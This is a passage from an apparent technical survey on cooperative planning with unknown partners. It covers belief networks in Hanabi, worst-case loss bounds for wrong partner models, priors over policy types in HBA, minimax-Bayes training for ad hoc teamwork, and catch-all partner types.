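An exact belief update requires knowing the partner's policy. In *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this requirement by training a neural network to predict the hidden state directly from the history of play. They tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and have to infer them from their partners' hints. Partners who train together often develop private conventions, such as using a hint about green cards to mean that the rightmost card is playable. Thirteen policies trained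 by the same method, SAD, averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with copies of themselves but only 6.26 with each other.

Muglich and colleagues trained belief networks on games played by one, six or twelve policies, then tested them on games played by a held-out policy. The networks trained on several policies predicted the hidden cards almost as well as a network trained on the held-out policy itself, so they had learned something about conventions in general. However, the held-out policies differed from the training policies only in their random seeds.

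Muglich and colleagues next tested whether such beliefs make search safer. They trained an agent to play well with six policies, giving it the multi-policy belief network's internal representation as an extra input. They then added search, with 200 simulated continuations for each legal move, and tested the agent with held-out partners. Some of these partners were trained with Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary conventions.

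| Test partners | Source of the beliefs | No search | Search with single-policy belief | Search with multi-policy belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | SAD policies | 12.36 | 12.03 | 12.47 |
| Other-Play | Other-Play policies | 18.30 | 17.99 | 18.41 |
| Other-Play | SAD policies | 18.11 | 18.68 | 18.99 |

Search with a single-policy belief lowered the agent's average score in the first two rows, as one would expect if a narrow belief leads search to replace good choices with worse ones. But the evidence is weak, because the drops are about 0.3 points with standard errors of about 0.8 to 1.1, and the same kind of search raised the score in the third row. Search with the multi-policy belief never lowered the average score, but its gains in the first two rows were not statistically significant. For a weaker agent, trained without the belief network, both kinds of search raised the average score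 in all three settings. This suggests that search with an imperfect belief helps most when the agent's own choices could be much better.

Later work on learned beliefs deals mainly with approximation error. In *Neural Bayesian Filtering*, one network compresses the belief into a vector, and a second generates new particles from it at every step, so no particle has to survive from one step to the next. Solinas and colleagues measured the method's error in estimating the positions of evaders in an arena with obstacles. With one evader, an ordinary filter with 32,768 particles had an error of 1.09, lower than the new method's 1.28. With five evaders, the new method had an error of 0.93 with 2,048 particles, and the ordinary filter had an error of 1.69.

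They also tested four movement policies that the networks had not seen in training. The new method did worst on an evader that hugs the walls, because the training evaders rarely went near them. But the filter was given the correct movement policy in every test, so it had to represent unfamiliar beliefs but never had to handle a partner whose policy it didn't know.

*Belief Embedding Tree Search* uses such a filter inside a planner. Like Level-Based Foraging, one of its test problems has a very large number of possible hidden states, in this case about a million (2²⁰). On that problem, the planner earned 14.97, while BetaZero, which also uses trained networks but keeps a particle set, earned 11.30. Solinas and colleagues attribute the difference to BetaZero's particles covering only a small fraction of the possible states. They suggest extending the method to games by using the players' policies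 to move the particles forward. That would still require a policy for each player, so a wrong list of policies would remain a problem.

### An experiment to separate the two causes

The POSGGym results don't show how much of the loss with unknown partners comes from the wrong policy list and how much from too few particles. Testing a planner with exact beliefs and a wrong policy list would isolate the effect of the list. This is feasible in a small game. The library lets researchers resize its environments, and if the partners act only on what they currently see, the planner doesn't need to track their histories. With 10,000 states and five listed policies, an exact belief would be 50,000 probabilities.

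The same planner should then play with exact beliefs and with particles, using the right list and the wrong one, at several search times. With the right list, switching from exact beliefs to particles shows how much return is lost to approximation. Switching to the wrong list while keeping beliefs exact shows how much is lost to misspecification. Combining particles with the wrong list would show whether the two losses add up or, as the rejection-sampling calculation suggests, make each other worse. The number of particles should stay fixed as search time increases, so that any change in returns comes from the search.

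If returns still fell with longer search when the beliefs were exact and the list was wrong, better filtering could not solve the problem. The planner would need better policies on its list or a limit on how far search can move it from its search policy. If returns fell only when particles approximated the beliefs, better filtering might be enough. Another version could calculate the belief from the partner's true policy but simulate the future with the wrong list. This would show how much of the misspecification loss comes from misjudging the present situation and how much from mispredicting what the partner will do next.

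## When is an incorrect set of policies good enough?

A planner can do well with partners whose policies are outside its prior. Early evidence comes from a pursuit game in which four predators chase one prey on a grid whose opposite edges join up. To catch the prey, they must block all four squares around it. In *Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain*, Barrett, Stone and Kraus (2011) replaced one predator with a planner and counted the steps until capture.

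The planner modelled teammates using four hand-written types. The "greedy" type heads for the nearest free square next to the prey, the "teammate-aware" type makes room for others, and the other two choose their moves partly at random. The planner updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chose its own moves with Monte Carlo tree search. If a teammate made a move that had zero probability under every type, the planner kept its previous beliefs. The unknown teammates were programs that computer science students had written for a workshop. Of the 41 programs, Barrett and colleagues used the 12 that could catch the prey within 15 steps on average on a 5 × 5 grid.

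On a 20 × 20 grid, teams with the planner needed 26.47 steps on average, compared with 37.83 when the student's own program controlled the fourth predator. On the 5 × 5 grid, the averages were nearly equal, at 10.26 and 10.40. The student's program is also a modest baseline, because it may not be the best response to its teammates. Even with known teammates, planning gained more over imitation on larger grids, so part of the advantage on the large grid may come from search rather than from a good set of policies.

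In another test, Barrett and colleagues added a fifth model to the planner's incorrect list of four. It was a decision tree that the planner trained on its teammates' moves during the episode. This reduced the average on the small grid from 10.26 steps to 7.98, so at least a fifth of the steps taken with the original list were avoidable. The learned model predicted only 26 per cent of moves correctly, when guessing among the five possible moves would get 20 per cent right. Barrett and colleagues believe that it helped mainly by keeping the planner from getting stuck in collisions, which suggests that a model can predict badly and still be useful if it corrects the errors that matter.

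How much a wrong model hurts performance also depends on how random the partners are. On the small grid, a planner that mistook teammate-aware partners for greedy ones needed 9.97 steps, compared with 5.92 with the right model. Mistaking one of the two randomising types for the other made little difference. Barrett and colleagues suggest that these types often choose the same actions, and that a plan for a random partner already allows for unexpected actions.

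A common origin does not make new partners similar enough to known ones. POTMMCP's returns fell in the 2023 test even though Schwartz and colleagues had generated the unknown partners by the same method as the known ones, changing only the random seed. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues tested a system called PLASTIC with more than 40 unknown pursuit teams. PLASTIC assumes some similarity between new and past teammates, but the researchers took no steps to ensure it in their experiments. Determining how much similarity is enough requires connecting prediction errors to losses in return.

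### A worst-case bound

Once the partner's policy is fixed, the planner faces a single-agent decision problem. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) constructs this problem by averaging the rewards and state changes over the partner's possible actions. A wrong partner model therefore gives the planner a slightly wrong decision problem. The partner model here is the posterior-weighted mixture of all the planner's types, which gives one prediction after each history.

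Let δ be the largest total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the predicted and true action probabilities after any history. If a driver slows with probability 0.85 and the planner predicts 0.9, the distance is 0.05. Assume every reward lies between 0 and R.

Take any fixed policy for the planner, and let D be the largest possible gap between its predicted and true value. At the current step, the wrong probabilities change the expected reward by at most δR. They also shift at most δ of the probability to different next histories. The return from there on lies between 0 and R / (1 − γ), so this shift adds at most γδR / (1 − γ). From the next step onwards the gap is at most D again, discounted by γ. Together,

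D ≤ δR + γδR / (1 − γ) + γD, and therefore D ≤ δR / (1 − γ)²

The planner chooses the policy with the highest predicted value. It may overestimate this policy by D and underestimate the truly best one by D, so

loss ≤ 2D ≤ 2δR / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 20,000 δR. No return can exceed 100R, so the bound is uninformative unless δ is below 0.005. For the driver who slows with probability 0.85, the bound on the loss is 1,000R, ten times the highest possible return.

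The bound on D is a form of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets errors accumulate until they exceed the total probability. They track how much the predicted and real distributions still overlap, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. With errors about the partner put into their formula, the loss is at most

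2δR / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ)]

At γ = 0.99, this is informative up to a δ of about 0.0099, roughly twice the earlier limit. Short episodes do not help much either. For H-step simulations with total return between 0 and 1, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a bound of Hδ on the simulation error's contribution to the error in value. For a 50-step episode, the loss is then at most 100δ, which is still informative only if δ is below 0.01.

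Some games are this sensitive to small prediction errors. Suppose a planner with a discount factor of 0.99 must choose permanently between working alone, which yields 0.99 per step, and a joint task, which yields 1 per step until the partner leaves. The planner predicts that the partner will never leave, so it values working alone at 99 and the joint task at 100, and chooses the joint task. The partner actually leaves with probability 0.01 at each step, which makes the joint task worth about 50. An error of one percentage point loses the planner almost half of the highest possible return, because a single unpredicted action ends all further reward.

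### Why losses are usually smaller

Few wrong predictions decide the whole future return, though the bound assumes that any of them could. When a predator in the pursuit game mispredicts a teammate's move, it may lose only a step or two, because the team can try again.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* shows that prediction errors also have no effect on the choice when the best action's true value exceeds the second-best's by more than twice the error in the estimated values. If a planner's estimates are off by at most 0.1 and going is truly worth 0.3 more than waiting, it will go, and its loss is zero.

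Many of a partner's actions do not affect the planner. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, describe a rover that may get help with route planning from a satellite. The satellite manages its battery and may serve other rovers, but the rover only has to predict whether it will receive a route plan at the next step. Their bound therefore depends only on errors in predicting the influences that affect the planner's own part of the problem.

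Even so, it takes the largest error over all possible histories. They consider this too conservative in many cases and suggest that an average might replace it. They tested this idea in the rover problem, a traffic network and a firefighting task. As they trained a neural network to predict the other agents' influence, its average error fell and the policy computed from its predictions earned more reward. This is encouraging, but both quantities improve with training, so the result is weaker evidence that average error could rank two unrelated lists of partner policies.

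An average also depends on which histories it includes. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second simulation lemma that uses the average error over the collected data, plus a term for how far the evaluated policy differs from the one that collected the data. The extra term is needed because a model may still be wrong about actions the data do not cover. An average can also hide rare dangers, such as the driver who seldom yields after dark.

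### Completing a task with the wrong types

Albrecht and colleagues ask whether HBA will still complete its task when its types are wrong. HBA receives a reward of 1 for reaching a final state and nothing otherwise. In one of their examples, the partner alternates between L and R, and HBA has to match the partner's move once. One of its types always plays R, and the other repeats L, R, R. Each predicts only about half of the partner's moves, but both correctly predict R for the second move, so HBA succeeds by then.

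Their analysis compares this planner with an informed one that always knows the partner's current and future types. It gives four guarantees, each stronger than the one before:

| If the informed planner | then the planner with wrong types | provided that |
|---|---|---|
| may complete the task | may complete it too | every action it chooses has some real chance of leading to completion |
| is certain to complete it | is certain to complete it | it enters only states that the informed planner might enter |
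| completes it with at least probability p | does so with at least the same probability | it chooses only actions that the informed planner might choose |
| completes it within t steps with at least probability p | does so within the same time, with at least the same probability | a probabilistic bisimulation relates the two |

The third guarantee holds exactly only without discounting, because a planner that discounts may prefer a faster route with a lower chance of success. The first three guarantees also require that the list is not "critical". A critical list can trap the planner in a set of states where it keeps choosing actions it expects to work, although only other actions would complete the task.

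A probabilistic bisimulation groups states into classes so that, from matching states, both planners have the same real probability of moving into each class, even if they take different actions. Final states can match only final states.

Suppose a planner and a partner have to carry a table through one of two doors. At each attempt the planner picks a door, and they get through if the partner cooperates. The planner's list of possible partners has only one type, which cooperates with probability 0.9 at the left door and 0.8 at the right, so the planner always picks the left.

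If the real partner goes along with probability 0.8 at both doors, the planner is wrong about the left door but loses nothing. The informed planner may pick either door, and both planners get through with probability 0.8 per attempt. The bisimulation matches "outside" with "outside" and "inside" with "inside".

If the real probability at the left door is 0.7, the bisimulation fails. The informed planner goes right and has a 0.96 probability of getting through within two attempts, compared with 0.91 for the other planner. Both will eventually succeed, so the second guarantee still holds. But if the partner never uses the left door, the list is critical. The planner tries the left door forever and assigns each attempt a 0.9 probability of success, because with only one type on the list, failures cannot change its belief. Albrecht and colleagues suggest including a model that learns the partner's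 behaviour, which would eventually stop the planner from repeating this choice.

Checking for a bisimulation requires knowing the partner's true policy and the rules of the environment. A designer who knew that policy could add it to the list, so the check is more useful for testing a short list against many candidate partners before the planner interacts with any of them. Efficient algorithms exist, but if the policies depend on the past, the states must include the relevant history, and the number of states can grow quickly.

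Like HBA, the analysis assumes full observability, and it covers only whether and when the planner completes the task. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy note that maximising payoffs is a different question. Bisimulation also requires probabilities to match exactly, so a door probability of 0.799 instead of 0.8 would fail the test, although it would reduce the planner's return by almost nothing. A designer who has the candidate policies can often learn more by simulating the planner with each one and comparing the planner's return with that of a best response. The difference, called regret, measures the loss directly, and simulation also works when the planner cannot see everything.

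### Similar behaviour and similar responses

Two partners can behave very differently and still have the same best response. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two agents who earn a reward by meeting at landmark A or landmark B. Some teammates take quite different routes to A, but the best response to all of them is to go to A. Rahman and colleagues call such differences superficial. An agent trained only with these teammates will go to A even when a new teammate heads for B.

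Small differences in behaviour can also change the best response. In the earlier intersection example, where a crash has a payoff of −5, going is better than waiting if the other driver yields with a probability above 5/6, or about 0.833. The planner should therefore go if that probability is 0.84 or 0.99, but wait if it is 0.82. A planner that mistakes 0.82 for 0.85 will go when it should wait, but this lowers its expected payoff by only 0.08 per encounter, because the two actions are worth almost the same near the threshold.

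The loss from a wrong prediction grows with the stakes. If the payoff for a crash is −1,000 instead of −5, a planner that assigns probability 0.9995 to the driver yielding will still go. If the true probability is 0.99, going is worth about −9, although the prediction was off by less than one percentage point. The payoff lost by using one partner's best response with another is therefore a better guide than the number of mispredicted actions when a designer decides which differences between partners matter.

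Keeping only one type for each best response is not always safe, because Bayes' rule weights types by how well they predict the partner, regardless of the best response to them. Dropping duplicates is safe when the types behave identically, and *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) groups such models of another agent without any loss of optimality.

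Suppose the crash cost is 5 again, and the list contains a driver who yields with probability 0.99 and one who yields with probability 0.8. The real driver yields with probability 0.88, so the planner should go, which has an expected value of 0.28. But the real driver's KL divergence is 0.19 nats from the 0.99 type and only 0.02 from the 0.8 type. The posterior therefore moves to the 0.8 type and the planner waits, even though going is the best response to the 0.99 type. For a planner that updates by Bayes' rule, a wrong list is good enough if the best responses to the types that come to dominate the posterior also work well with the real partner.

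## Does it matter how probability is spread over a given set?

After choosing a list of policies, a designer has to give each one a prior probability. Most experiments use equal probabilities, as the POSGGym study did, perhaps because a few observations usually outweigh any prior. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) tested whether the choice of prior matters by running HBA with ten different priors over the same types.

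### Ten priors for the same types

HBA played 78 repeated games, each with two players and two actions per player. These are all the distinct two-player, two-action games in which each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. Both players have the same favourite outcome in 21 of the games, but not in the other 57.

In each play, HBA considered ten types for its partner: the true type and nine generated at random. There were three ways of generating types. The first produces agents that follow a planned sequence of joint actions. If the other player departs from the plan, some of these agents don't punish it, some punish it for a while, and some punish it forever. The second evolves decision trees that respond to the other player's last three actions, and the third evolves small neural networks that can also randomise. HBA's partner was either a random type, for 100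 rounds, or one of two learning agents that predict HBA's actions from its past ones, for 10,000 rounds.

The uniform prior gives each of the ten types a probability of 0.1. A "random" prior gives five of them 0.0001 each and divides the remaining probability equally among the other five. It tests whether concentrating the probability has an effect by itself.

Four "value" priors favour types that promise a good result:

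ρ(πₘ) ∝ V(πₘ)¹⁰

Here V(πₘ) scores the first five rounds, assuming the partner is type m and HBA plays optimally against it. The utility prior uses HBA's payoff for V, and the Stackelberg prior uses the partner's. The welfare prior uses the sum of the two payoffs, and the fairness prior uses their product. The tenth power magnifies differences, so if HBA could earn 20 points with one type and 15 with another, the utility prior makes the first about 18 times as probable as the second.

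The last four priors use the same measures but start from the cost of a mistake. Let A(m, k) be HBA's loss if it plans against type k when the partner is really type m. The prior is the solution of a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem:

minimise l, subject to Σₖ A(m, k) ρ(πₖ) ≤ l for every type m

Suppose there are two types, and mistaking type 1 for type 2 gives a loss of 4, while the opposite mistake gives a loss of 1. The solution assigns a probability of 0.8 to type 1 and 0.2 to type 2, so the expected loss is 0.8 whichever type the partner is.

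This figure assumes that HBA draws one type from the prior and plans against that type alone, but HBA weighs all the types together. If its only options in the example are the best responses to the two types, it will always choose the response to type 1 and lose 1 if the partner is type 2. The bound l may therefore be wrong for HBA. Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge the simplification but consider it a reasonable approximation in many cases.

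### Why the prior had lasting effects

HBA often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and usually in under 20. Even so, the prior affected its average payoff long afterwards, with every way of generating types and every kind of partner. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they were small. In the examples that Albrecht and colleagues plot, the average payoffs under the ten priors differ by at most about 0.1 to 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 4. These are averages over many games, so the effect in a single game may have been larger.

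The prior can matter because it can change HBA's first few actions, and the partner reacts to those. This is clearest with a partner that punishes forever. If the prior leads HBA to depart from that partner's plan in the first round, learning the partner's type in the fourth round is too late to avoid the punishment. A learning partner may also settle into different habits depending on what it sees first.

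HBA planned one, three or five rounds ahead, and planning further ahead sometimes reduced the effect of the prior and sometimes increased it. Once a planner has identified its partner's type, looking far enough ahead can help it recover from poor first actions, which reduces the effect of the prior. The effect can increase if two types behave identically in the next round and differ only in the third. A planner that looks one round ahead will then choose the same action under any prior, whereas one that looks three rounds ahead may choose a different first action depending on which type the prior makes more likely.

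The effects were also predictable. Compared with the uniform prior, the utility prior consistently raised HBA's own payoff, while the Stackelberg prior raised the partner's payoff, the total and the fairness measure. The linear-programming versions gave similar results. The random prior was not consistently better or worse than the uniform one, so concentrating the probability does not by itself explain the gains. Albrecht and colleagues compare the utility prior to optimism. HBA starts by assuming that it can do well with its partner, and if play shows otherwise, it soon detects this and adjusts.

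That second step depends on the true type being on the list, as it always was in these experiments. When the true type is missing, an optimistic prior can either help or hurt, as two of the earlier intersection examples show. With the driver who yields more often when the planner goes, equal priors usually kept the planner waiting forever. A prior of 0.99 on the more yielding type would make it go, and it would probably keep going, gaining 0.4 per encounter. With the driver who always yields with probability 0.7, the same prior makes the planner go from the first encounter and lose an average of 0.8 each time, whereas equal priors would at least have made it wait at first. The designer can't tell from the list which of these situations the planner will face.

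### Training against the worst distribution

A designer can look for a policy that does acceptably well under any distribution over the list, instead of guessing which partners are likely. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea for a single agent in an unknown environment. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) applied it to unknown partners.

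Let U(π, σ) be the average return of policy π with partner σ, and let β be a distribution over the known partners. The average return under β is U(π, β) = Σ β(σ) U(π, σ), summed over the partners. The training problem is a game in which the policy tries to raise this number and an adversary, who chooses β, tries to lower it:

max over π of min over β of U(π, β)

If there are finitely many partners, states, actions and rounds, it makes no difference who moves first:

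max over π of min over β of U(π, β) = min over β of max over π of U(π, β)

To prove this, Villin and colleagues use the fact that a randomised policy is equivalent to drawing a deterministic policy at random before play begins. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so their returns form a finite table with a row for each policy and a column for each partner. One player chooses a distribution over the rows and the adversary chooses one over the columns. This is a zero-sum matrix game, so the minimax theorem gives the equality.

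A policy's average return over a set of partners can't be lower than its return with its worst partner, so the worst distribution for that policy puts all its weight on that partner. A policy that maximises expected return under its worst distribution therefore has the best possible worst-case return over the known partners, and it will earn at least that much on average however often each of them appears. A policy trained on a uniform distribution has no such guarantee for any other distribution.

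In practice, Villin and colleagues alternate between two kinds of small step. One adjusts the policy to raise its return under the current β. The other lowers the relative probability of partners with whom the policy already does well, so training concentrates on the difficult ones.

If every policy earns 0 with one partner and more with all the others, an adversary that minimises the policy's return will choose that partner every time, and the policy will learn nothing. Training on regret, the shortfall from a best response, avoids this because regret with that partner is always 0. However, computing regret requires a best response to every partner, which takes a lot of computation when the list of partners is long or the task is hard.

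### Results with new partners

Villin and colleagues first tested both objectives in a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The nine training partners included ones that always cooperate, always defect, copy the last move or choose at random. The policy also had to play with a copy of itself. For the test, the researchers sampled 512 new partners, each with action probabilities within 0.25 of a training partner's.

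| Trained for | Known partners: average return | Lowest return | Highest regret | New partners: average return | Lowest return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Worst-case regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Average return, uniform distribution | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |

With the known partners, each policy did best on the measure it was trained for, as the theory predicts. The policy trained for worst-case return mostly defects. This protects it against a partner who always defects, but two copies of it earn 3 each instead of the 12 they could have earned by cooperating, which explains the regret of 9. Villin and colleagues also found that this policy had not learned what to do after its partner cooperates, because the adversary had rarely paired it with a cooperative partner.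 They suggest that another policy could have the same worst-case return and do better elsewhere.

With new partners, the worst-case return stayed at 3.00. Villin and colleagues prove a general bound for this situation. Let ε be the largest distance between a new partner and the nearest known one, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. In a game of T rounds in which the largest reward per round is M, the worst-case return with new partners is lower than the original guarantee by less than

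ε T² M / 2

In this test ε is 0.5, T is 3 and M is 5, so the allowance is 11.25. This exceeds the original guarantee of 3.00, and no return can be negative, so the bound is uninformative. The bound is positive only when ε is below about 0.13. The allowance also grows with the square of the game's length. In a 50-round game with rewards between 0 and 1, it reaches the highest possible return when ε is 0.04.

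The worst-case return held up for a different reason. To earn 3.00 against a partner who always defects, the policy must defect for as long as the partner does. If a partner cooperates during one of these defections, the policy immediately gets 5 points. It therefore earns at least 3 against any partner, on the list or not. This guarantee exists because defecting is always safe in the prisoner's dilemma, so the result is little evidence that a worst-case distribution over known partners protects against unknown ones in general.

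The second test was a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen, each sees only part of it, and both receive 20 points for every soup they deliver. The training and test partners were two populations of ten neural networks, trained the same way from different random seeds. Villin and colleagues also used partners from Melting Pot, a public benchmark.

| Trained for | Lowest return, training partners | Lowest return, new partners | Lowest return, Melting Pot partners | Average return, new partners |
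|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | 225.3 | 66.0 | 224.9 | 195.7 |
| Worst-case regret | 144.3 | 65.1 | 148.7 | 172.2 |
| Average return, uniform distribution | 96.8 | 33.6 | 106.3 | 151.4 |

Training for the worst case roughly doubled the lowest return with new partners, from 33.6 to 66.0, and also raised the average. But 66.0 is less than a third of the same policy's lowest return with its training partners, 225.3. Part of the drop may be because the new partners were harder to score with. A policy that acts at random averaged 32.2 points with them, 42.8 with the training partners and 60.6 with those from Melting Pot. Unlike the POSGGym study, this study did not swap the two populations, so it can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity.

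It is also unclear how much of the gain came from robustness. A policy trained on the uniform distribution should have the best average with its training partners, because its training maximises that average. It averaged 209.7, but the policy trained for the worst case averaged 266.9, so uniform training had not found the best policy. Villin and colleagues suspect that the changing distribution worked like a curriculum that helped the policy explore. A planner that already has its partners' policies and searches for a response might not benefit from this.

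### Can a planner adopt the worst-case prior?

The trained policies in these tests keep no explicit belief about the partner, but a planner like HBA does. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that computing the worst-case distribution once and giving it to such a planner as its prior doesn't work in general. The planner computes a best response to its prior, and a best response to the worst-case prior need not have the best worst-case return.

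Suppose a planner and its partner are walking towards each other and must both keep left or both keep right. The planner earns 1 if it matches the partner and 0 if not, and the partner always follows one of the two conventions. If the prior gives probability q to a partner who keeps left, the planner's highest expected payoff is the larger of q and 1 − q. This is lowest at q = 1/2, so the worst-case prior gives each convention probability 1/2. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 1/2, so always going left is a best response, but it earns 0 with any partner who keeps right. Choosing a side by coin toss earns 1/2 on average with either partner, and no policy can guarantee a higher average.

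HBA happens to do well here because it breaks ties at random. POTMMCP takes the action that its simulations tried most often, so its choice depends on random variation in the search. Neither reliably randomises in the right proportions. In the earlier example, where the two mistakes lead to losses of 4 and 1, the lowest expected loss the planner can guarantee is 0.8, which it achieves by choosing the response to type 1 with probability 0.8. Breaking ties evenly would lead to an expected loss of 2 if the partner is type 1.

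In that example, the worst-case prior reverses the probabilities in the linear-programming prior. The adversary gives type 1 a probability of 0.2 and type 2 a probability of 0.8, so that both responses have the same expected loss. The linear-programming prior specifies how often the planner should use each response, whereas the worst-case prior describes how often the partner has each type. If a designer confuses the two and the planner draws its response from the worst-case prior, its expected loss with a type 1 partner rises to 3.2. To get the guarantee of 0.8, the planner has to draw a type from the linear-programming prior and plan against that type alone, as the linear programme assumes.

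Kleine Buening and colleagues tested three policies in randomly generated single-agent problems with five states: a best response to the uniform prior, a best response to the worst-case prior and an approximate minimax policy. The minimax policy was the most robust overall across six distributions of problems.

Randomising matters much less when the planner can learn. Suppose the same two walkers meet ten times and the partner keeps to one convention. After the first meeting the planner knows which side the partner uses, so it matches the partner in the other nine. If it always starts on the left, it earns at least 9, and if it tosses a coin for the first meeting, it earns 9.5 on average with either partner. The coin toss improves the guarantee by about 6 per cent, whereas in a single meeting it raised the guarantee from 0 to 1/2. With more meetings the percentage gain becomes negligible.

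This assumes that the planner can recover from its first mistake. If a partner refuses to cooperate after one mismatch, everything depends on the first choice, as in the single-meeting game. The prior had lasting effects in the 78 games for much the same reason. A designer can therefore check whether a wrong first action does permanent damage before working on the exact weights.

### Which partners reweighting covers

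A worst-case guarantee can considerably lower a planner's expected reward. At the intersection, going gives a reward of 1 if the other driver yields and −5 otherwise. Suppose the planner meets each driver once, and the two types of driver yield with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4. Waiting is the only safe choice, so the planner always waits. It gives up an expected reward of 0.4 with each driver of the first type, even if 999 drivers in 1,000 are of that type.

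*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) proposes a compromise for games in which a team searches for a flag hidden by its opponents. The designer supplies a rough prior over the locations. Locations that are rare under the prior must stay rare, but probability can move freely among the others, and the team minimises its worst-case regret over all the distributions this allows. The same restriction could keep a planner from preparing mainly for a partner it will almost never meet, although the method would still cover only the partner types in the given set.

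These guarantees cover a partner who follows one listed policy for the whole encounter, whatever the odds of each policy, but not one who combines the same familiar actions in a new way. Suppose that in the ten meetings the partner alternates between left and right, starting on the left, and that each listed convention allows for a rare slip, so that Bayes' rule never divides by zero. With equal priors, the planner guesses at the first meeting. After seeing the partner keep left, it expects left again and is wrong. The evidence is then balanced, so it guesses again, and the cycle repeats. It earns 2.5 on average, whereas it would earn about 9.5 with a known partner. A planner that recognised the alternation would earn 10.

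Changing the prior can raise this to 5 at most. The planner has seen left and right equally often before each odd-numbered meeting, and left once more than right before each even-numbered one. To predict every meeting correctly, it would have to expect left in the first case and right in the second. No prior over the two conventions makes it do both, because an extra observation of left would have to count as evidence for right.

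To do better with this partner, the planner needs a policy that can represent alternation, either included in its set from the start or learned during play. Designers can enlarge the set by hand or, as in *ROTATE* (2025), train against an adversary that generates new teammates instead of reweighting old ones. A planner that still meets a partner outside its set needs a way to detect that none of its policies fits, and a fallback for when that happens. One fallback is to toss a coin at every meeting. This would earn 5 points on average with any partner who keeps left or right, but with a partner who sticks to one convention, the planner could earn 9.5 by learning.

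## Which policies should the prior contain?

No weighting of two fixed conventions lets a planner predict a walker who alternates between left and right, so the prior needs other policies. A designer could add one vague type, generate a varied population or, at the extreme, consider every program a computer can run. The main options differ in what they cover, what they cost and how well researchers have tested them with planners:

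| Prior | What it covers | Main cost | Tests of planners with partners outside the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-all type | Any behaviour, with vague predictions | Can make the planner too cautious | Only a planner that had no other type |
| Generated population | Conventions that training happens to find | Training the policies | The POSGGym populations, none of them built to cover different best responses |
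| Types with adjustable parameters | All settings of a few known behaviours | Estimating the parameters during play | Unknown parameter values, but only familiar types |
| Capability estimates | What the partner is able to do | Making a joint plan for every guess | Simulated partners in household and cooking tasks |
| Finite-state controllers | Any behaviour that needs little memory | The number of candidates grows very fast | None in the POSGGym study |
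| Programs | In principle, anything a computer can do | Writing and running the candidates | Tests of prediction only |
| Policies learned from people | The habits of the people recorded | Collecting the data | Used as test partners for trained agents |

Most of the evidence about varied sets of partners comes from reinforcement-learning agents that train with one set and then play with another. These agents learn responses to their training partners, whereas a planner uses the policies in its prior to predict its partner's actions, weighting them by Bayes' rule according to how well they predict. A set that is good for training may therefore be a poor prior, and few studies have checked whether it is.

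### A catch-all type

In the earlier example, a partner yields with probability 0.7 and the planner's two types yield with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4. The posterior drifts to the 0.9 type, so the planner goes and loses 0.8 per encounter. Now add a third type that yields half the time. Its divergence from the partner is

D(0.7 ‖ 0.5) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082

The 0.9 type has a divergence of 0.154, so the log odds move towards the third type by about 0.071 nats per observation. The planner comes to predict that the partner yields half the time. It then assigns going a value of −2 and waits. The prediction is still wrong, but waiting is the right action. With equal priors, after fifty observations, about 22 per cent of planners would choose to go, compared with 45 per cent without the third type. After 1,000 observations, about 1 per cent would go with the third type included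 and about 77 per cent without it.

Even with this repair, the planner goes when its partner yields with probability 0.8, although going is the better choice only above 0.833. This happens because a partner who yields with probability above 0.732 is closer to the 0.9 type than to the catch-all.

The catch-all makes the planner too cautious when the penalty for a crash is smaller. If the penalty is c, going is worth p − c(1 − p) with a partner who yields with probability p. For the partner who yields with probability 0.7, this is positive whenever c is below 2.33. But the planner with the catch-all predicts 0.5, so it assigns a negative value to going whenever c is above 1. At a penalty of 1.5, it waits forever and forgoes 0.25 per encounter, whereas the planner without the catch-all would move to the 0.9 type and correctly go.

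A catch-all can also displace a type that is wrong about details but right about what matters. In *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) used types that nearly always have one preferred action out of five. They added 0.01 to the probability of every action and rescaled, which gives the preferred action a probability of about 0.96 and each of the others about 0.01. This noise keeps the posterior defined when the partner does something unexpected. But if the list also held a type that chose among the five actions at random, the posterior would come to favour that type for any partner whose actions the other types predicted less than about 66 per cent of the time. It would favour random movement over a driver model that is right 60 per cent of the time, even if that model is right about where the car is heading. The POSGGym results suggest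 that this would make planning worse, because POMCP, which treats the partner as random, generally did worse than planners with the wrong list.

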